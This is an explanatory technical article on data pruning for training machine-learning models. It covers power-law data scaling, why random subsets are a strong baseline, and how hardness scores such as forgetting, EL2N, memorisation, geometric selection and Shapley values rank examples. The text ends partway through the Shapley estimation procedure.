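# Data pruning and power-law data scaling: hardness scores, their limits and the strength of random subsets

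## What is data pruning, and what power law is it meant to beat?

Data pruning means removing examples from a training dataset before a machine-learning model trains on it. The aim is for the model to be about as accurate as one trained on the full dataset. Researchers also call this coreset selection, and much of the work concerns image classifiers, which train on pictures with labels such as "black swan".

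The *pool* is the full labelled dataset, and the *kept set* is the examples left after pruning, on which the final model trains. The *keep fraction*, r, is the size of the kept set divided by the size of the pool. (Some authors quote the share removed instead, so "30% pruning" means r = 0.7.) Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, define a pruning algorithm as any rule that takes a pool and a value of r and returns a subset exactly r times the size of the pool. Random selection meets this definition, and it is surprisingly hard to improve on.

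### How error falls with more data

The reason to prune is that extra data buys less and less. Over a wide range of dataset sizes, a model's error on new examples roughly follows a power law:

error ≈ a × n^(−ν)

Here n is the number of training examples, a is a constant, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the exponent. A small ν means slow gains. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope −ν.

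Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, give an example in which cutting error from 3% to 2% takes ten times more data. Under the power law, ten times more data multiplies the error by 10^(−ν). Setting that equal to 2/3 gives ν = log10(1.5), or about 0.18. Halving the error then takes about 51 times more data (2^(1/ν)). So a model with 3% error at 1 million examples reaches 2% at 10 million, 1.5% at 51 million and 1% at roughly 510 million.

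Measured error curves depart from the power law at both small and large dataset sizes. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 images per class did little better than guessing. With very large datasets, they expected error to level off at a floor that more data cannot lower, partly because some labels are wrong. Many later fits therefore add a constant to the formula and apply the power law only to the error above it. Subtracting a floor makes the remaining curve steeper, so exponents fitted with and without one are not directly comparable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

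Hestness and colleagues, then at Baidu, shuffled each dataset, cut it into random portions that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the best model at each size. The exponents they found were tiny for language models and much larger for classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but did not change its slope.

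Recent measurements still show slow gains, though the exponents vary widely. For small language models limited only by data, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted exponents of 0.185 on TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's tales, and 0.141 on Wikipedia text. Models trained from scratch matched both predictions. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, put the exponent near 1/3. They point to Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 family of language models, for which the original fit gave 0.28 and a later replication 0.37. In vision, *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports an exponent of only 0.03 for pretraining on 5,000 to 1 million remote-sensing images, after excluding runs that had got stuck.

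| Source | Model and data | Quantity | ν | Cut from 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Word-level language model | Loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Hestness and colleagues | ImageNet classifier | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% |
| Hestness and colleagues | ImageNet classifier | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 67% |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Small models, TinyStories | Loss above floor | 0.185 | 35% |
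| Cagnetta and colleagues | Small models, Wikipedia text | Loss above floor | 0.141 | 28% |
| Liu and Gore | Chinchilla, two fits | Loss above floor | 0.28, 0.37 | 48%, 57% |
| *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* | Remote-sensing image model | Pretraining loss | 0.03 | 7% |

(Top-1 error counts a prediction as wrong unless the model's first guess is right. Top-5 error allows five guesses. The last column follows from the exponent.)

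Researchers disagree about where the exponent comes from, which matters for pruning. Cagnetta and colleagues trace it to correlations between words in the text. Words far apart are only weakly correlated, and a model needs a lot of data to distinguish these correlations from sampling noise. More data therefore lets the model use longer contexts. In their account, the exponent follows from how quickly correlations fade with distance and how much each extra word of context helps. They tested this over contexts of a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those commercial models handle.

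Liu and Gore trace the exponent to the softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. On their account, learning signals shrink as the predictions sharpen, whatever the text. Large models read their training data roughly once, so the number of examples and the number of training steps grow together, and Liu and Gore think the number of steps is what matters. If they are right, choosing better examples would mostly lower the curve and leave its slope unchanged. Over more than 110 training runs, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) shows that reweighting the data by when models learn each token makes loss fall faster, a result that fits either view.

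### The standard procedure

Most pruning studies follow the same steps:

1. Train a cheap model, often called a probe, on the whole pool, usually for a short time.
2. Use it to give each example a score for how hard or informative it is. The score may reflect the probe's error on the example, for instance, or how often the probe forgets it.
3. Sort the pool by score.
4. Keep the top of the list, down to the chosen keep fraction.
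5. Train a new model from scratch on the kept set.
6. Measure its error on test data that nobody has pruned.

Ayed and Hayou call this family *score-based pruning* when an example's score does not depend on which others are kept. This makes the scores easy to compute in parallel, with total computation roughly proportional to the size of the pool. It also means that two near-identical pictures get near-identical scores, so both may be kept.

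The test set has to keep the original mix of easy and hard examples, because a kept set full of hard examples is a distorted sample, and error measured on it would be a poor measure of the model's performance.

Scoring the examples can take about as much compute as training once on all of them. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, Sorscher and colleagues averaged scores over ten probes trained for 20 epochs each. An epoch is one pass over the data, so scoring took 200 passes over the full pool. The final model then trained for 200 epochs on the kept set.

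### Why random pruning is the baseline

*Random pruning* selects the examples to keep at random, once, before training. A random tenth of a pool of 10 million examples is statistically equivalent to a dataset of 1 million collected from the same source, so a model trained on it falls on the original curve at 1 million examples. Hestness and colleagues in effect measured random pruning, since each point on their curves came from a random portion of a larger dataset.

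Under the power law, keeping a random fraction r of the data multiplies the error by r^(−ν). In the worked example, keeping a random half of the 10 million examples raises the error from 2% to about 2.3%, and keeping a random tenth raises it to 3%.

Results on ImageNet fit this power law closely. Sorscher and colleagues trained the same network on random subsets and got a top-5 error of 9.15% with all the data, 10.89% with 70% and 11.79% with 60%. Starting from the full-data error, the exponent of 0.488 that Hestness and colleagues had measured five years earlier predicts 10.89% and 11.74% for the two subsets, a closer match than the noise between runs would lead one to expect. With 90% of the data, the prediction is off by about half a point, which is roughly how far repeated runs of one setup can stray from their average.

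A score is therefore useful only if pruning with it raises the loss by less than a factor of r^(−ν). This is harder when ν is small, because the loss then changes little whether data is added or randomly removed. With ν = 0.066, randomly discarding half the pool raises the loss by only about 5%.

Random pruning also has a theoretical advantage. Ayed and Hayou show that as the pool grows, the average loss over a random kept set converges to the true loss over all possible examples. With a large enough pool, training on the kept set therefore still targets the true loss, however small the fraction kept. Scores that favour some examples don't have this guarantee. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* that in practice random selection tends to become suboptimal when more than about 90% of the pool is removed.

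### What pruning may save

Two studies can report opposite verdicts on the same score because they count different costs. There are four worth separating.

Ordinary pruning doesn't reduce the amount of labelling, because most scores compare the probe's answer with the correct one, so somebody has to label the whole pool first. Choosing which unlabelled examples to send to a human annotator is a separate field called active learning, though Moser and colleagues note that it shares many techniques with pruning. Some scores, including one from Sorscher and colleagues, don't need labels, so a team could use them to prune first and then pay to label only the examples it keeps.

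**Storage.** A kept set takes less disk space and is quicker to copy. This saving grows with every person who downloads the smaller version.

Each gradient step updates the model on a small batch of examples, so a smaller dataset means fewer steps per epoch. If the number of epochs stays fixed, keeping 60% of the data cuts the steps to 60%. If the number of steps stays fixed, the model sees each kept example more often and pruning saves no training compute. Sorscher and colleagues tried settings in between after removing 20% of ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy was 90.20% at fixed epochs and peaked at 90.56% with extra training, a gain smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Their paper is inconsistent about which rule they used elsewhere, as one appendix describes the ImageNet scaling runs as matched in steps, while another describes the main paper's ImageNet experiments as matched in epochs.

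A method can also reduce training steps without reducing storage. A rival scheme, *redrawn random subsets*, trains the model on a new random subset in every epoch. This takes as few steps as ordinary pruning, but the model sees much or all of the pool during training, so the whole pool has to stay on disk.

**Total time, including scoring,** is the hardest measure for pruning to improve. In the CIFAR-10 timings from *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* (2023), random selection took about a thousandth of a second and full training took roughly 4,500 seconds. Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, found that standard scoring plus training on the kept set took longer than training once on the full dataset.

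In Schmidt and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the time spent on scoring improved accuracy only slightly. When they removed half the pool using a score based on how much the model's predictions fluctuate during training, accuracy was 59.08% and the whole process took 1,367 minutes. A random half gave 58.56% with no scoring. When they scored only a tenth of the pool and estimated the other scores from similar images, the total time fell to 581 minutes, but accuracy fell to 58.51%, about the same as a random half. This shortcut did beat random selection on their other datasets.

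A score that takes a lot of compute can still save energy overall if many people reuse the result. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) estimates that removing a quarter of ImageNet saves 24–33% of the energy of a training run, so a score that uses as much energy as one full run makes up for it after three or four runs. Some scores are also quick to compute. In *Selectivity Drives Efficiency* (2026), which studies recognising places from photographs, selection added little to the total time and consistently gave better results than random pruning at the same 50% ratio.

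For a single run, the fairest test is probably the one in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (2026), which counts selection and training time together. A score counts as useful only if it gives higher accuracy than training on more random data for the same total time. The test is hardest to pass when the kept set is small, because training is short and scoring can take up most of the time.

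### What "beating the power law" means

Hestness and colleagues already wrote about beating the power law in 2017. They had found no change to the model that altered the exponent, and reasoned that a model would have to extract more from each additional example to beat it, perhaps with the help of data filtering.

In the pruning literature, beating the power law is a claim about a whole curve. Training on 80% of a dataset with no loss of accuracy is useful, but it gives only one point. The curve plots error against the size of the kept set, m = r × n, where r is the fraction kept and n is now the size of the pool. With random pruning, the error depends only on m, so a bigger pool makes no difference. With a good score, a bigger pool helps, because the best million examples out of 10 million should be better than the best million out of 2 million. For each m, the experimenter looks for the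 pool size that gives the lowest error. Pruning beats the power law if the curve through those lowest points falls faster than m^(−ν). Sorscher and colleagues claim it can fall exponentially, at least in theory, but only if r shrinks as the pool grows.

That axis counts only the m examples kept, not the pool they were chosen from. Going from 2 million to 10 million candidates while keeping 1 million leaves m unchanged, but 8 million more examples must be collected and scored, and most scores also require labels for them. Beating the power law in this sense saves storage and gradient steps, but it may take more labels and total time than training without pruning. Sorscher and colleagues propose pruning a huge dataset once and training many models on the result, which spreads the extra work across them.

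## How do confidence, forgetting and feature distance rank examples?

The ideal score for an example would be the extra error a model makes when that example is missing from the training data. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model for every example in the pool, so researchers use substitutes that need less computation. Some scores measure a probe model's uncertainty about an example, and others track how its predictions change during training. A third kind uses the example's position relative to the rest of the pool instead of predictions.

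### Confidence scores

For each picture, a classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one per class. If p₁ is the largest of them and p₂ the next largest, three common scores turn the list into a measure of uncertainty:

- least confidence = 1 − p₁
- margin score = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)
- entropy = −Σ p ln p, summed over all the classes

These definitions come from Guo, Zhao and Bai's *DeepCore* (2022), a code library that re-implements a dozen selection methods so researchers can compare them under the same conditions. A higher value means the model is less certain about an example, and the pruner keeps the examples with the highest values. The reasoning is that a model has little left to learn from a picture it already classifies with confidence. The gap p₁ − p₂ roughly approximates the distance to a decision boundary, because a picture near the boundary between two classes gets similar probabilities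 for both.

Suppose a probe gives a picture a probability of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox. The table shows the picture's scores, including EL2N from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite's *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021). EL2N measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

| Score | Label is cat | Label is dog | Label is fox |
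|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| EL2N | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

If the label is cat, EL2N is √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62. If the label is dog, it is √(0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2²) = 0.88. The other three scores don't depend on the label, although the probe needs labels for training.

Least confidence and EL2N differ most when the probe is confidently wrong. If it gives cat a probability of 0.98 and the label is dog, least confidence is 0.02, so a pruner using that score would discard the picture as easy. EL2N is 1.39, close to its maximum of √2 (about 1.41), so a pruner using EL2N would keep it. Which choice is better depends partly on whether the label is right.

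The confidence scores can also rank examples differently. Suppose a second picture gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It has the same least-confidence score as the first picture. The margin score ranks it as harder (1.0 against 0.8), but entropy ranks it as easier (0.69 against 1.03) because the probe gives one class zero probability.

Confidence scores take little compute, since they need one trained probe and one pass over the pool. Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, trained for 10 epochs, which may be too few. According to Paul and colleagues, Coleman and colleagues (2019) found that selecting examples after at least 50 epochs of probe training beat random selection but did worse than selecting after a full run.

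A probe can also train for too long. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distill on a Diet* that large networks eventually fit even hard or mislabelled training examples. The loss is then small on nearly every example and barely separates them. Least confidence and entropy should have the same problem.

Two other methods look for the decision boundary more directly. DeepFool finds the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would change the predicted class, and keeps the pictures that need the least change. Contrastive Active Learning keeps pictures whose predictions differ sharply from those of their close neighbours. Moser and colleagues note that DeepFool's repeated search steps can take a lot of computation and that the contrastive method has to compare many pairs of examples.

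### Forgetting events

During training, a network may classify a picture correctly, get it wrong after a few more updates, and later get it right again. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, called each change from right to wrong a *forgetting event*. Testing every example after every update would take too long, so they checked an example only when it came up in a training batch:

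1. Set every example's count to zero.
2. Draw the next batch and record which of its examples the network classifies correctly.
3. If the network got an example right the last time it came up and gets it wrong now, add one to that example's count.
4. Update the network on the batch and go back to step 2 until training ends.

The pruner then removes the examples with the fewest forgetting events. An example the network never gets right has none, so Toneva and colleagues treated its count as infinite to avoid ranking it as easy.

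They justify the score by analogy with support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. They also found that the more often the network forgot an example, the further off it tended to be when it got that example wrong (a rank correlation of −0.74 between the forgetting count and the average margin at those errors).

In another experiment, the network trained in turn on 5,000 pictures that it had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once. Training on the forgettable pictures barely reduced accuracy on the unforgettable ones, but training on the unforgettable pictures caused much more forgetting of the forgettable ones. This suggests that the forgettable pictures contain most of what the network needs to classify the unforgettable ones.

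In CIFAR-10, 15,628 of the 50,000 training pictures (31.3%) were never forgotten in any of five runs. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the share was 91.7%. Toneva and colleagues removed 30% of CIFAR-10, starting with the least forgotten pictures, and got about the same accuracy as with the full dataset. Removing 35% lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. On MNIST, they could remove 80% and still get about the same accuracy.

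Because so many examples have a forgetting count of zero, and Toneva and colleagues broke ties at random, the score worked almost as a yes-or-no filter up to that 30% mark. It separated the images the network had forgotten from those it had not, without ranking the unforgotten ones.

The result also held in a recent test with a different network. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, found that pruning by either forgetting or EL2N could remove roughly 40% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of MNIST with negligible loss. On CIFAR-10, however, a random subset of the same size was only about two points worse.

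Most of the computation needed for forgetting scores is a full training run, which was 200 epochs in the original study. The ranking was reasonable after 25 epochs and stable after 75. A smaller network can also do the scoring. Toneva and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to prune the data for a WideResNet. The ResNet-18 took two hours to train and the WideResNet took eight. The WideResNet stayed close to its best accuracy with 30% of the data removed. At a fixed number of epochs, removing that much data should save about 2.4 hours per WideResNet run, slightly more than the scoring took.

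Moser and colleagues warn that forgetting counts can vary a lot with the random seed and the learning-rate schedule. The original measurements were fairly stable across seeds, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs. Summing the counts over five runs and comparing them with the sum over another five raised the correlation to 0.98. But averaging over runs takes a lot of compute. Freese and Theunissen used ten full runs, or 2,000 epochs in total, for their forgetting scores.

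### Gradient length and prediction error

Paul and colleagues wanted a score that works after only a few epochs. They began with the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in the network's weights that would reduce the loss on an example. Their first score, GraNd, is the expected length of this gradient at a given point in training:

GraNd(x, y) = E ‖gradient of the loss on (x, y)‖

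Here x is the picture, y is its label, and E is an average over networks trained from different random starting weights.

A bound on each example's influence justifies GraNd. Removing one example from a training step changes the rate at which the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. The constant is the same whichever example is removed, so ranking examples by GraNd also ranks these limits on their influence.

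An example with a small score therefore can't matter much at that step. A large score is weaker evidence that an example matters, because the gradients of several examples may cancel out. The bound also applies only to a single step, whereas pruning removes an example for the whole run.

GraNd needs a separate gradient for every example, and Moser and colleagues found that it had the highest runtime of all the methods they reviewed. EL2N is a shortcut. With the usual classification loss, an example's gradient is a sum over classes:

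gradient = Σ (p_c − y_c) × (gradient of the network's raw output for class c)

Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. If the output gradients are roughly perpendicular to one another and similar in length, the length of the whole sum is roughly proportional to the length of the error vector:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p − y‖

Paul and colleagues found that the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs. Unlike GraNd, EL2N needs only the network's predictions.

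Some later work, including the survey by Moser and colleagues, squares the length of the error vector before averaging. This doesn't change the ranking for a single network, but it can when scores are averaged over several. Suppose two networks both have an error of 0.6 on one picture, and errors of 0.1 and 1.0 on another. The plain average ranks the first picture as harder (0.60 against 0.55), while the average of squares ranks the second as harder (0.51 against 0.36).

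Paul and colleagues found that scores averaged over ten networks worked better than scores from a single network, while averaging over more than 10 to 20 runs added little. The networks don't have to be trained just for scoring. Developers often train many versions of a network to find good settings, and scores averaged over nine such versions worked as well as scores from networks with the best settings. Scores from one type of network also worked for another.

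The original EL2N paper claimed that pruning with the score could remove half of CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy, and even a slight gain. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it says in one passage that 25% of the examples can be removed "without any loss in test accuracy", but reports a 1% drop in another.

These experiments kept the number of gradient steps fixed, at 78,000 for both datasets, so the pruning saved no training compute.

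### The claim about untrained networks

The first version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also made the more surprising claim that GraNd scores from untrained networks, averaged over several random initializations, picked much better subsets than random selection. That would have made it possible to score examples before any training.

Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected that these scores mostly measured the size of the input. In a simple linear classifier, the gradient's length is ‖p − y‖ × ‖x‖, where ‖p − y‖ is the size of the prediction error and ‖x‖ is the input norm, the length of the vector of pixel values. An untrained network's error is about the same for every picture, so ‖x‖ determines most of the ranking. Kirsch found a strong rank correlation between the input norm and GraNd at initialisation in three CIFAR-10 codebases.

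Neither GraNd at initialisation nor the input norm beat random pruning in Kirsch's experiments. If the original claim had held, the input norm would have been a score that needs very little compute.

Kirsch traced the discrepancy to a bug in Flax, the software library that the original study used. When the code tried to load the network saved at step 0, Flax treated the zero as if no step had been given and loaded the latest saved network. The scores labelled "initialisation" therefore came from trained networks. This fits Kirsch's finding that GraNd scores from epoch 20 performed about as well as the original paper had reported for untrained networks.

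Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper to say that scores at initialisation don't perform well, although its discussion still says that pruning can work "sometimes even at initialization". Kirsch did reproduce the EL2N result at epoch 20.

The corrected paper also tests three label-free variants of the scores. None significantly beat random selection when keeping half of CIFAR-10, which is weak evidence against confidence scores. One variant measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform, so selecting the highest scores keeps the images the probe is most sure about.

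### Memorisation

Memorisation comes closest to the ideal score, because it measures what happens when an example is missing. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use this definition:

memorisation of example i = P(correct on i, after training with i) − P(correct on i, after training without i)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. The score is near 0 if a network classifies a picture correctly whether or not the picture was in its training data, and near 1 if it does so only when the picture was in the training data.

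It rests on the idea that image collections have a long tail, with many unusual kinds of picture appearing only once or twice. A network can't work out the label of a one-off picture from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise the label. This helps when the test set contains a similar picture.

Estimating the score directly for 50,000 examples takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data. About 70% of the networks train on any given example and the rest don't, so the same networks can be used to score every example. By their error bound, 2,000 networks give each score a typical error of at most about 0.05.

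The results support the long-tail idea. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 2.6.

Feldman and Zhang also found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which one memorised training picture clearly improved accuracy on one test picture. Removing the training pictures in those pairs lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, and nearly all of the loss was on the paired test pictures. Some of the benefit came from near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100 and account for almost all of the strongest pairs. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and in those pairs the two pictures usually looked alike without being from the same set of photographs.

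The score takes too much compute for ordinary pruning, and Feldman and Zhang used it to study memorisation. It is closely related to the Shapley value, a method of dividing credit among contributors. As one shortcut, they trained only the network's last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. This found 38 CIFAR-100 examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. The other layers had already been trained on the whole dataset, and most of the memorisation seems to happen in those layers.

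### Distance in feature space

Geometric methods choose examples by the positions of their embeddings and need no predictions. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network, often one built for another purpose, computes for each picture, placing similar pictures close together. Geometric methods assume that pictures close together are redundant, so their quality depends on the embedding. Moser and colleagues show that the results of two of these methods, herding and k-center greedy, vary on CIFAR-10 with the network that supplies the embedding.

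**Herding** adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the average embedding of the kept set closest to that of the pool. But a matching average doesn't guarantee a representative set. If a pool has equal numbers of pictures at −1 and +1 and one unusual picture at 0, that picture alone matches the average exactly.

**k-center greedy** aims for coverage. The goal is to choose the kept set so that no pool example is far from its nearest kept example:

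minimise the largest value, over all pool examples x, of the distance from x to its nearest kept example

Finding the best solution is computationally infeasible for large datasets, so the greedy version repeatedly adds the example furthest from everything kept so far. Each addition requires computing the distance from the new example to every example in the pool, so keeping half of CIFAR-10 takes about 1.25 billion distance calculations. The rule also favours outliers, because they are far from everything else. Moser and colleagues add that good coverage may not match the decision boundaries a model has to learn.

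Sorscher and colleagues proposed the **prototypes** method for ImageNet. They took embeddings from SwAV, a network trained on ImageNet pictures without labels, and grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. An example's score is its distance to the nearest cluster centre, or prototype. The pictures nearest a centre tend to be near-copies of one another, so the method removes them first and keeps the unusual ones.

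Sorscher and colleagues found that the number of clusters could be ten times higher or lower than the number of classes without affecting performance. They reported that this score could discard 20% of ImageNet without sacrificing accuracy, about as well as the best label-based score they tried. Later papers call the method *prototypicality*, and it remains a standard baseline, for example in *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026). It takes little compute if a suitable embedding already exists, but otherwise someone has to train the embedding network first.

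All three methods use distances, but the prototype method scores each example separately, so it can keep two near-identical outliers. In k-center greedy, once one of them is kept, the other ranks low because it is close to a kept example.

### Scoring a whole set at once

Submodular functions extend this idea by giving a value to the whole kept set. A set function is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding an example to a small set raises the value at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. One common choice is facility location:

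f(S) = sum, over every pool example, of its similarity to the most similar example in the kept set S

In a pool of three pictures, A and B are near-copies with a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.1 to both. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, so keeping only A gives a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.0. Adding B raises this to 2.1, while adding C raises it to 2.9. A pruner using this function would keep A and C, even if B looked just as hard as A.

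Graph cut is the other common choice. It rewards similarity between the kept set and the pool, and subtracts a penalty for similarity among the kept examples:

f(S) = (total similarity between S and the pool) − λ × (total similarity within S)

The weight λ sets how strongly redundancy counts against a set. (Moser and colleagues print only the second part of the formula.)

Finding the best set is again infeasible, but adding the example that raises f most at each step reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best value, provided that adding an example never lowers f, as is the case for facility location. This guarantee covers only f, and a set with a high f may still train a poor model.

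These methods need the similarity between every pair of examples. For ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the full table would need nearly 7 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Selecting separately within each class reduces this to about 7 gigabytes.

Gradient-matching methods apply similar reasoning to gradients. GraNd scores each example by the length of its own gradient, whereas CRAIG looks for a small weighted set of examples whose gradients add up to nearly the same total as the whole pool's. CRAIG treats this search as a facility location problem. GradMatch adds examples one at a time to reduce the remaining mismatch and penalises large weights. Moser and colleagues say that these methods often speed up training but aren't designed to improve accuracy on new examples. The methods also need a gradient for every example in the pool.

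### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to get the information in a full training run from less training. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a score called DUAL. It uses the probability that the network gives to the true class over a window of several epochs:

DUAL = (1 − average probability) × (standard deviation of the probability)

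The first factor measures difficulty, and the second measures how much the prediction moves. An earlier score used only the second factor. That works over a full run, but early in training the easiest examples move first and get the highest scores. The difficulty factor corrects for this. If the probability stays at 0.1 throughout the window, DUAL is zero, even though EL2N would rank the example as very hard.

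In *Coresets from Trajectories*, Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025) train a network on the full pool and record the loss on every example after each epoch. A training example's score is the correlation between its epoch-to-epoch changes in loss and the changes in average loss on held-out examples of the same class. They keep the highest-scoring examples in each class. The method requires storing only one number per example per epoch.

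On ImageNet, the low-scoring pictures tended to be atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Such pictures also have the most forgetting events, so pruning by this score tends to discard pictures that pruning by forgetting would keep. Nagaraj and colleagues report that their method usually matches or beats other leading methods, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hardest examples are always the most valuable.

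They also prove that training on high-scoring examples converges almost as well as training on the full pool. The proof only covers sets where every score is close to 1, which choosing a fixed fraction of the pool doesn't ensure.

Another score works when the training history is missing. Wu and colleagues study distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one that somebody else has already trained. They briefly fine-tune the large network on held-out data and then compute the following for each training example:

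score = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the example's gradient, and H describes how sharply the held-out loss curves in each direction. In practice they replace H with one number per weight. The score is then close to a squared GraNd score in which each weight counts differently. Its ranking agreed more closely with EL2N, and with a training-history score called AUM, than a ranking by the large network's loss did. (AUM is the average gap during training between the network's output for the labelled class and its highest output for any other class.)

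To reduce labelling costs, the 2026 label-efficient method starts with a small labelled set, trains a model to guess the remaining labels, and computes AUM or DUAL scores from these guesses.

The table shows what each score needs before anyone can compute it.

| Score | Training needed first | Uses true labels to score? |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence, margin, entropy | One network, 10 epochs in Guo and colleagues | No |
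| Forgetting events | One network, 25 to 200 epochs | Yes |
| GraNd, EL2N | Ten networks, about 20 epochs each | Yes |
| Memorisation | 2,000 to 4,000 networks, each on 70% of the pool | Yes |
| Herding, k-center greedy, prototypes | None, if a good embedding exists | No |
| DUAL | The early part of a training run | Yes |
| Correlation of loss differences (Nagaraj and colleagues) | One network on the full pool, plus held-out data | Yes |
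| Influence score (Wu and colleagues) | A trained network, plus brief fine-tuning | Yes |

### How far the rankings agree

Sorscher and colleagues compared how different scores rank ImageNet images. Three gave fairly similar rankings, with rank correlations above 0.7: EL2N, memorisation and a form of ensemble disagreement that counts how many of ten models misclassify an image. The rankings from the other scores varied much more.

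On CIFAR-10, Kirsch found that the scores fell into two groups with little correlation between them. In the first, GraNd and EL2N scores from partly trained networks agreed strongly with each other and with forgetting counts. In the second, GraNd at initialisation agreed with the input norm. The low correlation between the groups would be expected if the second mostly measures the magnitude of pixel values.

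The evidence on whether EL2N correlates with memorisation looks contradictory. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) quotes a rank correlation of 0.78 from Sorscher and colleagues. But Paul and colleagues found no apparent correlation on 1,015 CIFAR-100 examples, using memorisation values from Feldman and Zhang.

The choice of examples is a likely explanation. Feldman and Zhang found the same number of strong pairs, 1,015, in CIFAR-100, and a training picture needed a memorisation score of at least 0.25 to be in one. If the examples came from that list, Paul and colleagues were comparing the two scores only among heavily memorised pictures. A score that separates easy pictures from hard ones well can still rank the hard ones poorly.

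*Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) points out that scores vary from one training run to the next, so a correlation between two scores should be compared with how consistent scores usually are. If a score correlates with itself at only 0.9 across runs, a correlation of 0.8 with another score is close to the most one could expect.

Two highly correlated scores can still produce quite different kept sets. Suppose two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.7. If each is used to keep half of the pool, the two kept sets share about 75% of their examples, compared with 50% by chance. If each is used to keep a tenth, the sets share just under half.

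## Can Shapley values say which examples to keep?

Memorisation measures how much an example matters when a network trains on most of the pool. The same example might matter more to a network trained on only ten others, and less to one that already has a near-copy of it. The Shapley value averages over all these cases. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a reward among players who earn it together. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied it to training data in *What is your data worth?* and called the result *Data Shapley*.

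The examples are the players, and the reward is the model's performance on held-out data. Put the pool in some order, add the examples one at a time, and retrain the model after each addition. An example's *marginal contribution* is the change in performance when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [V(examples before i, plus i) − V(examples before i)]

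Here V(S) is the performance of a model trained on the set S. Equivalently, the Shapley value is the example's contribution averaged over all subsets of each size, then averaged over the sizes with equal weight.

### The fairness axioms

Four conditions together single out the Shapley value:

- **Null player:** an example that never changes performance gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two examples that contribute equally to every subset get equal values.
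- **Linearity:** if the performance measure is a sum of two others, each example's value is the sum of its values under the two.
- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the performance of the model trained on the whole pool.

*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) shows that a family of values satisfies the first three conditions if efficiency isn't required. The family includes *leave-one-out*, the drop in performance when one example is removed from the full pool. Ghorbani and Zou listed only these three conditions, so they weren't quite right to state that the conditions fix the value up to a constant factor. They also rejected leave-one-out for failing the conditions, but it meets all three.

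### Estimating the values

An exact calculation needs a trained model for every subset of the pool, and a pool of 1,000 examples has more than 10^300 subsets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values with a method they call truncated Monte Carlo:

1. Shuffle the pool.
2. Go through it in order, retraining with each new example and recording the change in performance.
3. Stop once performance is within measurement noise of the full-pool result, and count all later contributions as zero.
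4. Reshuffle and repeat, averaging each example's contributions until the averages settle.

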